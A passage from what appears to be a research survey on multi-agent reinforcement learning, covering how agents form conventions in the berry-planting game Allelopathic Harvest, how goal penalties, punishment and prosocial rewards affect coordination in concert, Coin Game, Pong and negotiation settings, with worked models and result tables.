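The proof assumes that the field already has one colour and doesn't explain how agents could get there. When all the agents shared a taste but started with five colours in equal numbers, planting stalled once the leading colour held about 58% of the 685 plants. Köster and colleagues argue that beyond that point, every agent would benefit from more planting but prefers to eat and let others plant, even if its favourite colour is already winning.

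The agents avoid recolouring the whole field, though the work would be small compared with the benefit. It would take 548 plantings, or about 23 per agent in an episode of 8,000 steps. If ripening followed the cube rule, plants of the leading colour, with its 58% share, would ripen at only a fifth of the maximum rate.

Free-riding may be only part of the explanation. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Most of the benefit from early planting arrives over thousands of steps, so training would give an agent almost no credit for it. An agent could therefore stop planting too soon even if it were the only one in the field. Repeating the experiment with a higher discount factor, or rewarding every agent for the group's total, would help separate the two explanations.

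### How the largest group's colour wins

To study the start-up problem, Köster and colleagues varied the size of the yellow group and divided the remaining agents equally among red, green and blue. In some runs yellow spread widely and the agents ate many berries, while in the others no colour got far ahead and the harvest stayed poor. The seven runs with high consumption all had a large yellow group, but some runs with a large yellow group still failed. When the largest group was too small, agents planted very little of the most common colour.

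In a longer experiment, 11 of the 24 agents preferred red, just short of a majority. Groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred three other colours, and nobody preferred the fifth. At first each group planted its own colour, and green and yellow survived for a while as secondary colours. Then the blue group began planting red, and later the yellow group did too. Total planting fell throughout, which suggests the agents were undoing each other's work less often. Runs with different random starting networks gave similar results.

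The cube rule helps explain why an agent would plant a colour it likes less. Suppose each colour's share of the field matches the share of agents that prefer it, with 11 red plants for every 4 yellow ones. One more red plant then adds about (11/4)³, or 21, times as much to the harvest as one more yellow plant. An agent that prefers yellow scores double for yellow berries, but it still gains about ten times as much by planting red. Planting yellow would be better for it only if there were at least 79% as many yellow plants as red ones. This would be true at the start of training, when the colours are equal, but not once red plants outnumber yellow ones by enough.

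The concert game has a similar threshold, set by one partner's policy. In the berry field, the combined planting of all the other agents matters, so a large group has an advantage even if its members learn no faster than anyone else.

### Measuring how much is convention

A field could be mostly red because the group has settled on a convention or because most agents prefer red. To distinguish these cases, Köster and colleagues compare the actual field with what tastes alone would produce. If every agent worked only for its favourite colour, and all were equally able to change the field, each colour's share would match the share of agents who prefer it. The degree of conventionality is the distance between these expected shares and the actual ones.

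Their definition allows any standard measure of distance. The table for the population of 11, 5, 4 and 4 uses half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Field | Red | Favourite of the group of 5 | Favourite of each group of 4 | Nobody's favourite | Distance from tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes alone | 45.8% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Nobody plants | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.27 |
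| Red at 58%, the rest equal | 58% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.23 |
| All red | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.54 |

With this distance, an untouched field scores higher than one that is 58% red. Köster and colleagues do count the stalemate between colours as one of the game's stable conventions, alongside five partial and five complete single-colour states. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have agreed on anything, so it needs to be read together with the leading colour's share.

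### Strong tastes and mixed groups

A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its preference is strong enough. In another test, 16 agents preferred red and scored 2 for it, while 8 preferred green and scored more for it in each successive run. Both groups scored 1 for anything else. When the smaller group's preference was very strong, the field shifted toward green.

Under the cube rule, if red has twice as many plants as green, an agent who prefers green gains more by planting green only if it scores more than 8 for it. A minority with a strong taste therefore keeps planting its own colour when a minority with a mild taste would switch. Larger rewards can also speed up learning, as they do for two gradient learners, but the optimiser used here, RMSProp, adjusts each update for the size of recent gradients, which probably removes much of that effect.

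Köster and colleagues also tested whether a group does better when a few members care much more than the rest. They compared three groups of eight. In two groups, every member scored 3 for its favourite, while in the third the scores ranged from 2 to 5 with the same average. The uniform groups were generally more successful. Köster and colleagues had expected the varied group to do well, because research on human collective action suggests that highly motivated individuals can act first and bring the others along. They suggest that a group must act alike to reach critical mass.

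Another possible reason is that the varied group contains more members with weak tastes. Nobody scores below 2, so for every member who scores 5, at least two must score below 3 to keep the average at 3. If planting is worthwhile only above a certain intensity of taste, the varied group could have fewer planters even though its average is the same.

The evidence is also thin, because there were only six runs, each comparing the varied group with the average of two uniform ones. If one colour wins clearly in each run and all three groups are equally likely to win, the varied group falls below that average two times out of three. It would do so in all six runs about 9% of the time by chance.

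### Removing rivals and punishing dissent

Social scientists disagree about whether the power to punish helps a group act together. In Allelopathic Harvest, it hindered coordination. When Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam, the agents established a convention more thoroughly, as shown by the lower average entropy of the colour mixture. Entropy is highest when all the colours are equally common and zero when only one remains. Walls that divided the field into four quadrants increased conflict, since agents who couldn't easily avoid each other zapped more.

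Zapping can be useful to an agent without supporting any convention, because it removes a competitor for nearby berries, whatever colour that competitor has been planting. The removal lasts 200 steps, or 2.5% of an episode.

Punishment had a different effect when agents learned to direct it at the same behaviour. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) used a version with 16 agents and three berry colours. Half the agents scored twice as much for red berries as for others, half scored twice as much for green, and none preferred blue. A first zap froze its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score.

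All the agents received a public record of these punishments, including the occasions when an agent could have zapped another and didn't. Each used the record to train a classifier, a network that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

Across 20 runs, the leading colour's average share rose above 50%. Agents with the classifier also earned more total reward than agents without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how agents used them. Agents who planted a rival colour, or ate without planting, were punished more than those who planted the leading colour.

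However, the classifier amplified whatever pattern appeared early in training, whether or not it was a good choice for the group, and some runs settled on blue. The two studies used different ripening rules and penalties, so they don't give a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a punishment beam is more likely to support a convention if agents agree about what to punish.

### Mutual benefit or majority capture?

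Everyone may have gained in the run with 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents. The cube rule gives a rough estimate of how much. In a field that is 58% red, with the other four colours equally common, an agent who prefers yellow could expect about 12 times as much reward as in a field with five equally common colours, even though most of the berries are worth only 1 to it. An agent who prefers red could expect about 24 times as much. These figures include all the berries that ripen, and agents can't necessarily eat them all. But if the minority also gains, it doesn't need to be forced to accept red.

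The other reading is that the largest group imposed its preference on the rest. Once the population settles on red, agents that prefer red earn twice as much per berry as the others, and nothing in the game compensates the others. The results don't show how large the resulting gap in rewards was, because Köster and colleagues measured success by the total number of berries eaten, which counts a red berry the same whether or not the agent that eats it prefers red.

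This outcome scores highest on some welfare functions. If each agent eats one berry, all the agents together earn 35 points in an all-red field and 29 in a field of the colour that the group of five prefers. If failure earns close to zero, the product of the agents' gains is also highest when the field is always red. The worst-off agents get 1 point per berry whichever colour fills the field. They could get more only if the groups got their favourites in different episodes, but agents in a test with changing partners couldn't switch conventions from one episode to the next.

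Smaller groups accept red because they gain more from it than from failure, but the same reason would apply to any other colour. Red wins because more agents plant it at the start. Strong tastes can overcome that advantage. When the four groups were equal, making one colour brighter was enough to decide the winner.

The blue outcome found by Vinitsky and colleagues fits neither reading well. It can be better for everyone than failing to coordinate, but no group gets its favourite colour. An all-blue field also isn't Pareto-optimal, because an all-red field would give half the agents more and the other half no less. This is a counterexample to a second theorem by Köster and colleagues, that every single-colour field is Pareto-optimal if the population has at least two different favourites. The theorem needs the further condition that some agent prefers the colour in question.

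### Visitors, fixed rules and unequal abilities

Later work has used the same environment to test how agents behave among unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that included the 16-player version as one of four games. In some scenarios, the submitted agents joined a population that already planted mostly red or mostly green. In another, visitors that planted one of those two colours joined a population of submitted agents. The final evaluation covered 23 teams and 51 scenarios across all four games.

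The winning team didn't use learning. In the berry game, its agents followed a fixed rule: go to the nearest ripe berry, or if there is none, turn the nearest non-red plant red. They also zapped any green agent within range on the way. The team entered a second version that preferred green. The rule doesn't depend on which colour the residents plant, so the agents keep planting their own colour even in a population with a different convention.

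The team was ranked on its average over four games, so its win doesn't show that insisting was the best approach in this one. Trivedi and colleagues also found that high-scoring teams often left the other agents in the scenario with low rewards. The scoring counted only what the submitted agents earned, so it didn't penalise a team for imposing its convention on the other agents at their expense.

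Another team used colour to tell friends from strangers. When the berries were uniform in colour, its agents turned themselves blue, an unpopular colour, so that they wouldn't zap each other by mistake. The team had accidentally swapped the codes for red and blue and performed poorly in this game. Still, using colour this way would make it harder to infer from an agent's colour which convention it supports.

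*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest with a statistical model that estimates each entry's abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. High-scoring entries did particularly well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries had a higher estimated ability to follow conventions than some of the leaders. The analysis pools all four games, and some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, so it can't show how well any entry followed conventions in the berry field alone.

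*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses two groups, one preferring red and one preferring blue, and limits half of each group to moving every second turn. It compares ordinary training with a method that adds fairness penalties. The measure of conventionality assumes that all agents are equally able to change the field, and the slower agents break that assumption. If most of them preferred the same colour, that colour could become less common even if the groups were equal in size and had equally strong tastes, and the measure would count the difference as convention.

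## What changes when an agent is penalised for its partner's goal?

In the concert game and the berry field, an agent that gives way still earns something. A designer could instead make an agent lose reward whenever its partner's goal is met. Giving way would then earn less than failing to coordinate, so an agent would no longer have an immediate reason to give way.

### Three meanings of "penalty"

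Researchers use the word "penalty" for at least three things. A goal penalty is a term in an agent's reward function that lowers its reward when its partner achieves the partner's goal. Harm is a loss that one agent's action causes another. Punishment is a response to a partner that has broken an agreement.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) used a goal penalty, harm and punishment in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. For the goal penalty, they changed the video game Pong so that the player who scores gets 1 and the other loses 2. The harm is in their Coin Game, where an agent loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour, but loses nothing when the partner takes coins of the partner's own colour. For punishment, they built agents that stop cooperating for a while when a partner cheats.

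An agent that is penalised for its partner's goal has a reason to block the partner. An agent that harms its partner has no direct reason to stop, because the loss appears only in the partner's reward. Punishment gives the partner a reason to keep to the agreement, and it may not reduce either agent's reward as long as both comply. These categories can overlap. In Pong, scoring is both the partner's goal and the action that does the harm.

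### A worked model of one round

The thresholds below come from a worked model, not an experiment. Two agents choose between Bach and Stravinsky as before. Each gains 1 if they meet at its favourite and loses *c* if they meet at its partner's. If they choose differently, both get 0.

| | Agent 2 goes to Bach | Agent 2 goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to Bach** | 1, −*c* | 0, 0 |
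| **Agent 1 goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | −*c*, 1 |

Dividing the original concert payoffs by 3 gives the same table with *c* = −2/3. A positive *c* reverses the sign of an agent's payoff for giving way.

As before, *q* is the probability that agent 2 goes to Bach. Agent 1's expected reward is *q* from Bach and −*c*(1 − *q*) from Stravinsky, so Bach is better by *q* + *c*(1 − *q*). If *c* is above 0, this difference is positive for every *q*. Agent 1's favourite, Bach, is therefore its dominant action, meaning that it is better whatever agent 2 does. Stravinsky is likewise dominant for agent 2, so the only equilibrium is a permanent mismatch in which both get 0.

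At *c* = 0, always meeting at Bach is still an equilibrium, since agent 2 gets 0 whether it goes there or not. A penalty of 0.01 is enough to remove this equilibrium. Two gradient learners would then end at the mismatch from every starting point, but they could take a long time to get there. If both start at Bach and each changes its probability of going there by 0.05 times its gradient at every step, agent 2 takes 2,000 steps to stop going, so after a short training run the pair could look as if it had settled on a compromise.

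A shared coin no longer helps in a single round. If the coin comes up Stravinsky for both agents, agent 1 does better by going to Bach alone. The game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, with giving way as the cooperative action, but if both agents give way, they also miss each other and get 0. They can gain only if exactly one gives way, so they need a way to share the gains, such as taking turns.

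An agent can be penalised somewhat for its partner's success without reaching this point. Suppose each agent in the original concert game subtracts *w* times its partner's reward from its own. Agent 1 then gets 3 − 2*w* at Bach and 2 − 3*w* at Stravinsky. Giving way is still better than a mismatch as long as *w* is below 2/3. At *w* = 0.8, the game is equivalent to one with *c* = 0.29, and at *w* = 1, to one with *c* = 1.

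### When taking turns benefits both

Suppose the agents always meet, and a share *x* of their meetings are at Bach. Agent 1 then averages *x* − *c*(1 − *x*) per round, and agent 2 averages (1 − *x*) − *cx*. Agent 1 gains only if *x* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), and agent 2 gains only if *x* is below 1/(1 + *c*). Both can gain only if *c* is below 1.

| Penalty weight *c* | Shares of Bach that benefit both | Average for each with equal turns |
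|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 17% to 83% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 33% to 67% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 47% to 53% | 0.05 |
| 1 or more | None | 0 or less |

Each meeting adds 1 − *c* to the agents' combined reward. At *c* = 1 this is zero, so one agent's gain equals the other's loss. When *c* is above 1, each meeting lowers the combined reward, so the agents maximise it by avoiding each other.

If the penalties differ, agent 1 gains only if *x*/(1 − *x*) is above *c_1*, and agent 2 gains only if it is below 1/*c_2*. Both can gain only if *c_1* × *c_2* is below 1, so an agent with a penalty above 1 can still find a compromise if its partner's penalty is low enough. With penalties of 2 for agent 1 and 0.3 for agent 2, both gain if between 67% and 77% of the meetings are at Bach.

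The agents also have to care enough about the future. Suppose they take strict turns, and if either refuses, neither ever gives way again. An agent whose turn it is to give way loses *c* now and gains 1 in the next round, and this pattern then repeats. With a discount factor of γ, continuing to alternate is worth (γ − *c*)/(1 − γ²), while refusing is worth 0. Strict alternation therefore holds only if γ is at least *c*.

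Longer turns require more patience. If each agent's turn lasts *k* rounds, the condition becomes γ^*k* ≥ *c*. With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, turns can last up to six rounds. At seven, the agent that gives way first does better by withdrawing.

### Keeping to the turns

In the original concert game, a mismatch is a punishment. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of normal policies, a rule for detecting deviations and a set of punishment policies. In one of their examples, the response to a deviation from Bach is to keep going to Bach. With a goal penalty, however, a mismatch spares the agent that should have given way a loss of *c*, so only the loss of its own future turns can deter it from refusing.

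Permanent withdrawal is a fragile way to impose that loss, because learning agents sometimes act at random. If each agent chooses the wrong concert in 1% of rounds, the arrangement lasts about 50 rounds on average. Under a milder rule that works at the same discount factor, the agents could repeat a missed turn until the agent that owes it gives way. An agent that refuses only delays an arrangement that is worth something to it, so it gains nothing by refusing if γ is at least *c*.

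Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a similar difference in the Coin Game. One type of agent permanently stopped cooperating as soon as its partner took an unexpected action. Two such agents playing each other averaged 2 points each, the same as two agents trained selfishly. The other type estimated how much its partner had gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once the total gain passed a threshold, the agent stopped cooperating just long enough for the partner to lose more than it had gained. Two of these agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 earned by two that always cooperated. This design requires separately trained cooperative and selfish policies and knowledge of the partner's rewards, so independent learners are unlikely to discover it by themselves.

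*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that random actions are a problem. It varied the amount of exploration and the harshness of the payoffs, with 30 runs for each combination. Cooperation fell smoothly as either one increased, and fell further when both did. However, the agents shared a single policy, so the result may not apply to independent learners.

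The size of a punishment must also scale with the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that let agents reward or penalise each other, including one that uses tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the token must be worth at least 1. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, it would have to be worth at least 10, although the agents' preferences would be the same. Altmann and colleagues instead base the incentives on differences between the agents' rewards. They prove that this makes cooperation individually worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that agents will learn to cooperate.

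A goal penalty applies every time the partner succeeds, no matter how fair the split is, whereas the loss-aversion term in the Battle of the Exes applies only while the partner is ahead.

### A neutral third option

Suppose the agents can also meet at a jazz concert that pays *m* to each. Taking equal turns gives each an average of (1 − *c*)/2, so jazz is better for both if *m* is higher than this. In the original concert game, this threshold is 0.83 on the scale used here, just above jazz's value of 0.8. The threshold falls to 0.25 at *c* = 0.5 and to 0 at *c* = 1, where any jazz concert with a positive payoff is better than taking turns.

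The agents can also keep meeting at jazz without memory, patience or punishment, because either would get 0 by leaving. Meeting there is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round. The permanent mismatch is still an equilibrium, and learners might end up in it. An agent whose partner chooses evenly among the three concerts expects 1/3 from its favourite and *m*/3 from jazz. If *m* is below 1, both agents therefore start by moving towards their favourites. As each stops visiting the other's favourite, the expected reward from its own favourite falls, and jazz becomes the better choice, provided that both still try it often enough to meet there.

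### Why a designer might exaggerate a penalty

With these penalties, the product that the Nash welfare function maximises becomes:

(*x* − *c_1*(1 − *x*)) × ((1 − *x*) − *c_2x*)

Agent 1's gain is zero at *x* = *c_1*/(1 + *c_1*), and agent 2's at *x* = 1/(1 + *c_2*). The product of the gains is highest halfway between these two points. With penalties of 0.5 and 0, the points are 1/3 and 1, so the Nash solution gives agent 1 its favourite in two thirds of the rounds. The table compares this split with others.

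| Share of meetings at Bach | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

All three welfare functions give more than half of the meetings to the agent with the larger penalty. Under the Nash solution, agent 1 averages 0.5, the same as it would get if neither agent had a penalty. Agent 1's penalty lowers only agent 2's average, however large that penalty becomes.

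An agent could therefore gain by overstating its penalty to whoever applies the formula. If neither agent really has a penalty but agent 1 claims one of 0.5, its share rises from a half to two thirds. A claim of 4 would raise it to 90%. But if agent 1 claims 2 and agent 2 claims 0.6, the product is 1.2 and no split appears to benefit both, so they would fail to agree even though both could gain.

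The designers of independent learners could have a similar reason to exaggerate. Suppose agent 2 keeps the original concert payoffs, while agent 1's designer values a Stravinsky meeting at 2 but trains agent 1 with −1 for it and 3 for a Bach meeting. Agent 1 now learns to insist on Bach from any starting point. The penalty works as a commitment, because agent 2 learns to join agent 1, as it would with any partner that never gives way, and agent 1's designer gets 3. If both designers penalise their agents for meeting at the other's preferred concert, the agents never meet and both designers get 0.

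### Harm in the Coin Game

No published experiment seems to vary *c* across these thresholds in a game where both agents must agree on a goal. The best-known environment with a built-in loss, the Coin Game, instead tests whether agents avoid harming each other.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, a red and a blue agent move around a five-by-five grid. An agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. They trained 100 pairs in which each agent maximised its own reward, and these agents learned to take every coin. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards took only coins of their own colour.

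*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which used the same payoffs, notes that two greedy agents should average 0. Each agent gains half a point per coin on the board because it collects half of the coins. It loses the same amount because a quarter of the coins are its own colour but go to its partner. If both took only their own colour, each would average half a point per coin.

The agents agree on which cooperative outcome is best, and neither loses anything when its partner collects its own coins. If the loss were reduced from 2 to 1, two greedy agents would lose less, but each would still gain 1 from taking any coin. In the penalty model, by contrast, changing *c* directly changes how an agent ranks its own actions.

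Later work has generally kept the fixed loss. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a three-by-three grid with one coin of each colour always present. If both agents reach the same coin together, each gets 1 and the coin's owner also loses 2. Testing a goal penalty directly would require changing the rule so that an agent loses *c* when its partner collects a coin of the partner's own colour.

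### Varying the penalty in Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) came closer to varying *c*. Two independent neural-network Q-learners played Pong. An agent always lost 1 when its partner scored, but its own reward for scoring, ρ, ranged from 1 down to −1. When ρ is positive, the agent's penalty for its partner's goal is 1/ρ times its reward for scoring.

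| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Equivalent *c* | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | No finite value | 4.3 | 408 |

The agent that has just scored must serve to restart play. If it never chooses to, random actions still restart the game after slightly more than 400 frames. As the relative penalty grew, the agents became slower to serve, and at ρ = 0 they no longer served deliberately. This fits the model's prediction that agents with *c* above 1 do best by avoiding the game.

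The agents withdrew later than they should have. At ρ = 0.75, two equally good players each lose an average of 0.125 per point, yet the agents still served quickly. One reason may be that Q-learning tends to overestimate future rewards. At ρ = 1, where the two agents' rewards always sum to zero, both predicted rewards near 0.5 in most situations, and an agent that wrongly expects to win has a reason to serve. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ.

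At negative values of ρ, an agent is also penalised when it scores, so neither gains by ending a rally. At ρ = −1 the agents averaged 655 hits per point, and some rallies could have continued indefinitely. The agents can therefore cooperate when they share a goal, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when their goals conflict and the penalty is small, because every positive value of ρ it used corresponds to a *c* of at least 1, where turn-taking can't benefit both. The figures come from ten games per setting with trained agents, and the variation between games doesn't show how much the results would differ with another training run.

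The modified Pong used by Lerer and Peysakhovich pays an agent 1 for scoring and −2 when its partner scores, which gives the same preferences as ρ = 0.5. Their selfishly trained agents also competed to score, and averaged −7 per game against each other. Agents trained on the summed reward gently hit the ball back and forth and averaged −1. Unlike in the concert model, an agent in Pong can score without its partner's agreement, so refusing to serve doesn't protect an agent whose partner is willing to serve.

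Game developers have used the same kind of penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for a team sports game in which each team loses reward whenever the other gains it. A multiplier sets the size of the loss, and the developers report that it had a "huge effect" on behaviour. They don't report a systematic comparison of different multiplier values.

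### Varying conflict and alignment

In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) varied the conflict between two Q-learners in a game with two actions. When the conflict parameter α is 0, both agents gain by choosing the same action. As α grows, one of them increasingly prefers that their actions differ. Schmid and colleagues ran 25 trials of 4,000 steps for each value of α.

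The learners' total reward followed the highest possible total as long as matching was best for the pair. Once a mismatch offered a higher total, the learners earned less than that total. This result doesn't directly give a threshold for *c*, because α changes what one agent gets from a mismatch. The description also attributes the preference for a mismatch to the column player in one place and the row player in another.

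Schmid and colleagues then let each agent offer its partner a payment for choosing a particular action. The total stayed at or near the highest possible value for every α. In the penalty model, a similar payment would remove the need to take turns. If *c* is below 1, agent 1 could pay agent 2 any amount between *c* and 1 to come to Bach, and both would gain in a single round.

Agents may also be unsure how far their interests agree. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game in which two agents each have four coins and either keep or invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by *f* and divides the result equally. Each invested coin returns *f*/2 to the agent that invested it, so a selfish agent should invest only if *f* is above 2.

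Orzan and colleagues trained ten neural-network Q-learners in pairs, with *f* between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents saw *f* exactly in one condition and with random noise (standard deviation 2) in another. For comparison, the last column below gives a calculation of how often a selfish agent would invest if it did so whenever the noisy value was above 2, which is the best rule for such an agent when all values of *f* in the range are equally likely.

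| True *f* | Invested, exact value | Invested, noisy value | Best selfish rule with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

Noise sharply reduced investment at *f* = 3.5, where investing is best for both agents. The agents invested only about half as often as they would have under the selfish rule, so the missing information doesn't fully explain the drop. They seem to have learned to be too cautious. Without noise, the agents also invested often at *f* = 1.5, where a selfish agent shouldn't. Simpler Q-learners that stored their values in a table stopped investing there. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may have carried over behaviour from games with higher values of *f*.

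This evidence concerns uncertainty over incentives, not goal penalties, since investing helps the partner at every value of *f* and no agent loses because its partner does well. But a similar problem could arise near *c* = 1, where only a narrow range of splits benefits both agents and a small error could make an acceptable split look bad.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a research platform, offers a more direct way to vary alignment. It can keep a game's rules fixed while training agents on their own rewards, on their own rewards plus weighted shares of the others', or on the group's average reward. A negative weight on the partner's reward would penalise an agent for its partner's goal, but none of the three settings is designed to do this.

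*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) discusses experiments that vary the correlation between agents' targets in a resource-sharing game. When agents controlled the same resources, they lost less reward if their targets were more closely aligned. When each independent Q-learner had a private copy of the resources, alignment couldn't affect what it learned. The paper deserves little weight as evidence about penalties, because it is a single-author preprint that summarises experiments from a companion study, and its formula predicted friction less well than a simpler model. The design also can't test complete opposition, because with four agents the correlation can't fall below −1/3 if it is the same for every pair.

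Correlation is also a poor substitute for *c*. In the original concert game, the agents' rewards for the two kinds of meeting have a correlation of −1, because each agent prefers the one the other likes less. The correlation is still −1 when *c* is 0.5 or 5. If the agents choose at random and mismatches are included, the correlation in the original game is 0.85. To tell whether both agents can gain from a compromise, an experiment has to compare each agent's rewards for meeting with its reward for failing to meet.

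## What makes agents share the gains instead of one side giving way?

Most of the pairs described so far settled on one outcome, and the agent that preferred the other gave way every time. A designer who wants a more even result can change the agents' rewards or how the agents learn from them, add a third party, or give the agents a memory of past rounds. In the concert game, some of these changes do not affect which agent gives way.

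### Adding the partner's reward

Suppose each agent adds *w* times its partner's reward to its own. Agent 1 then scores 3 + 2*w* for a meeting at Bach and 2 + 3*w* for a meeting at Stravinsky. The difference is 1 − *w*, so the conflict shrinks as *w* rises and disappears at *w* = 1, where both agents score 5 at either concert. They still have to coordinate, because they score 0 if they go to different concerts. Above *w* = 1 they disagree again, because each agent now prefers its partner's favourite.

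This doesn't make the agents share the gains. If a fraction *x* of their meetings are at Bach, agent 1 averages 2 + 3*w* + *x*(1 − *w*). This average is highest when every meeting is at Bach if *w* is below 1, and doesn't depend on *x* if *w* = 1. Equal weights don't change which concert the pair reaches either. Agent 1 moves towards Bach when *q* is above (2 + 3*w*)/(5 + 5*w*), and agent 2 does when *p* is above (3 + 2*w*)/(5 + 5*w*). These thresholds add to 1, so with equal learning rates the dividing line stays at *p* + *q* = 1.

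If only one agent takes its partner's reward into account, that agent ends up with less reward. Suppose agent 1 learns from the average of the two rewards while agent 2 learns from its own. Agent 1's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and agent 2's stays at 0.6, so the pair reaches Bach only if *p* + *q* is above 1.1. This happens from about 40% of starting points instead of half. Agent 1's expected reward over all starting points falls from 2.5 to 2.4, and agent 2's rises to 2.6.

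Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found the opposite in a different kind of game. In a Stag Hunt, each agent either hunts a stag, which pays well only if both do it, or forages for mushrooms, which is safe. They proved that giving either agent more concern for its partner enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting. Suppose joint hunting pays 2, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays −3. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 80% likely to hunt. An agent that averages its own reward with its partner's needs only 40%, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone.

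The proof relies on both agents ranking joint hunting first. In the concert game they rank the equilibria differently, so one agent's concern for its partner only makes the partner's preferred equilibrium more likely. In the simple two-player Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. It helped little in a grid version where the stag chases the nearest agent, because random exploration rarely brings both agents to the stag together. In a five-player game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

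### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

A year later, in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent, and the best possible total was 12. The agents exchanged offers until one repeated the other's offer or they had made 30 offers between them.

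"Prosocial" has a different meaning here. A selfish agent's reward was the points it earned from the deal. A prosocial agent received its own points only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive score, and otherwise it lost 0.5. An agent of either kind also lost 0.5 if there was no deal. The scores below are fractions of the 12-point maximum.

| Pair | Reached a deal | Reached an optimal deal | Average scores |
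|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents | 96% | 82% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Two selfish agents | 88% | 75% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| One selfish, one prosocial | 92% | 87% | 0.73 and 0.55 |

The two selfish agents had the same kind of reward, yet one consistently earned more. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents can't reach a deal, so one has to learn to compromise. The prosocial pair split the points almost evenly, although nothing in their reward favoured an even split over any other optimal deal. Sunder and colleagues seem to have trained only one pair of each kind, so the even split might not recur with other random starting networks. Two selfish agents that had trained with different partners agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

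When agents negotiated with 38 human players, selfish training mainly hurt the humans. The agents averaged between 0.57 and 0.61 whichever reward they had trained on. The humans averaged 0.57 to 0.62 against prosocial agents but only 0.39 to 0.44 against selfish ones, partly because more of those negotiations ended without a deal.

### Mixing a private preference with a shared task

Agents can also share a task but disagree about how to do it, like musicians who want to please the same audience but have different tastes. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a mixture of two rewards:

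α × (shared task reward) + (1 − α) × (private reward)

They then work out when the best outcome for the task is an equilibrium. Suppose an agent would gain *g* in private reward by abandoning that outcome, while the task reward would fall by *l*. The agent has no reason to do so if α is above *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a private gain of 2 and a task loss of 3, α only has to be above 0.4, so agents can keep to the best outcome without being selfless.

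The theorem covers a single round and assumes the agents predict their rewards correctly. It shows that the best outcome is stable, but other equilibria may exist, and learners might reach one of those instead. If the private rewards are those of the concert game, no agent gains by leaving a meeting, so the condition holds for every α and doesn't help predict which concert the pair will choose.

In experiments by Durugkar and colleagues, agents trained on some mixtures of the task reward and their private rewards did better at the task than agents trained on the task reward alone. An imitation-learning method inferred each agent's private reward from examples of its preferred policy. In one game, four predators had to surround a prey within 100 steps. A search over 34 training runs found a mixture, with α between 0.09 and 0.35 for the four agents, that let them catch the prey in about 18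 steps on average, less than half the time of the strongest baseline. In another game, four agents each played one note of a chord. With the best mixture from 29 runs, which had α between 0.49 and 0.98, they scored more than three times as high as with task-only training.

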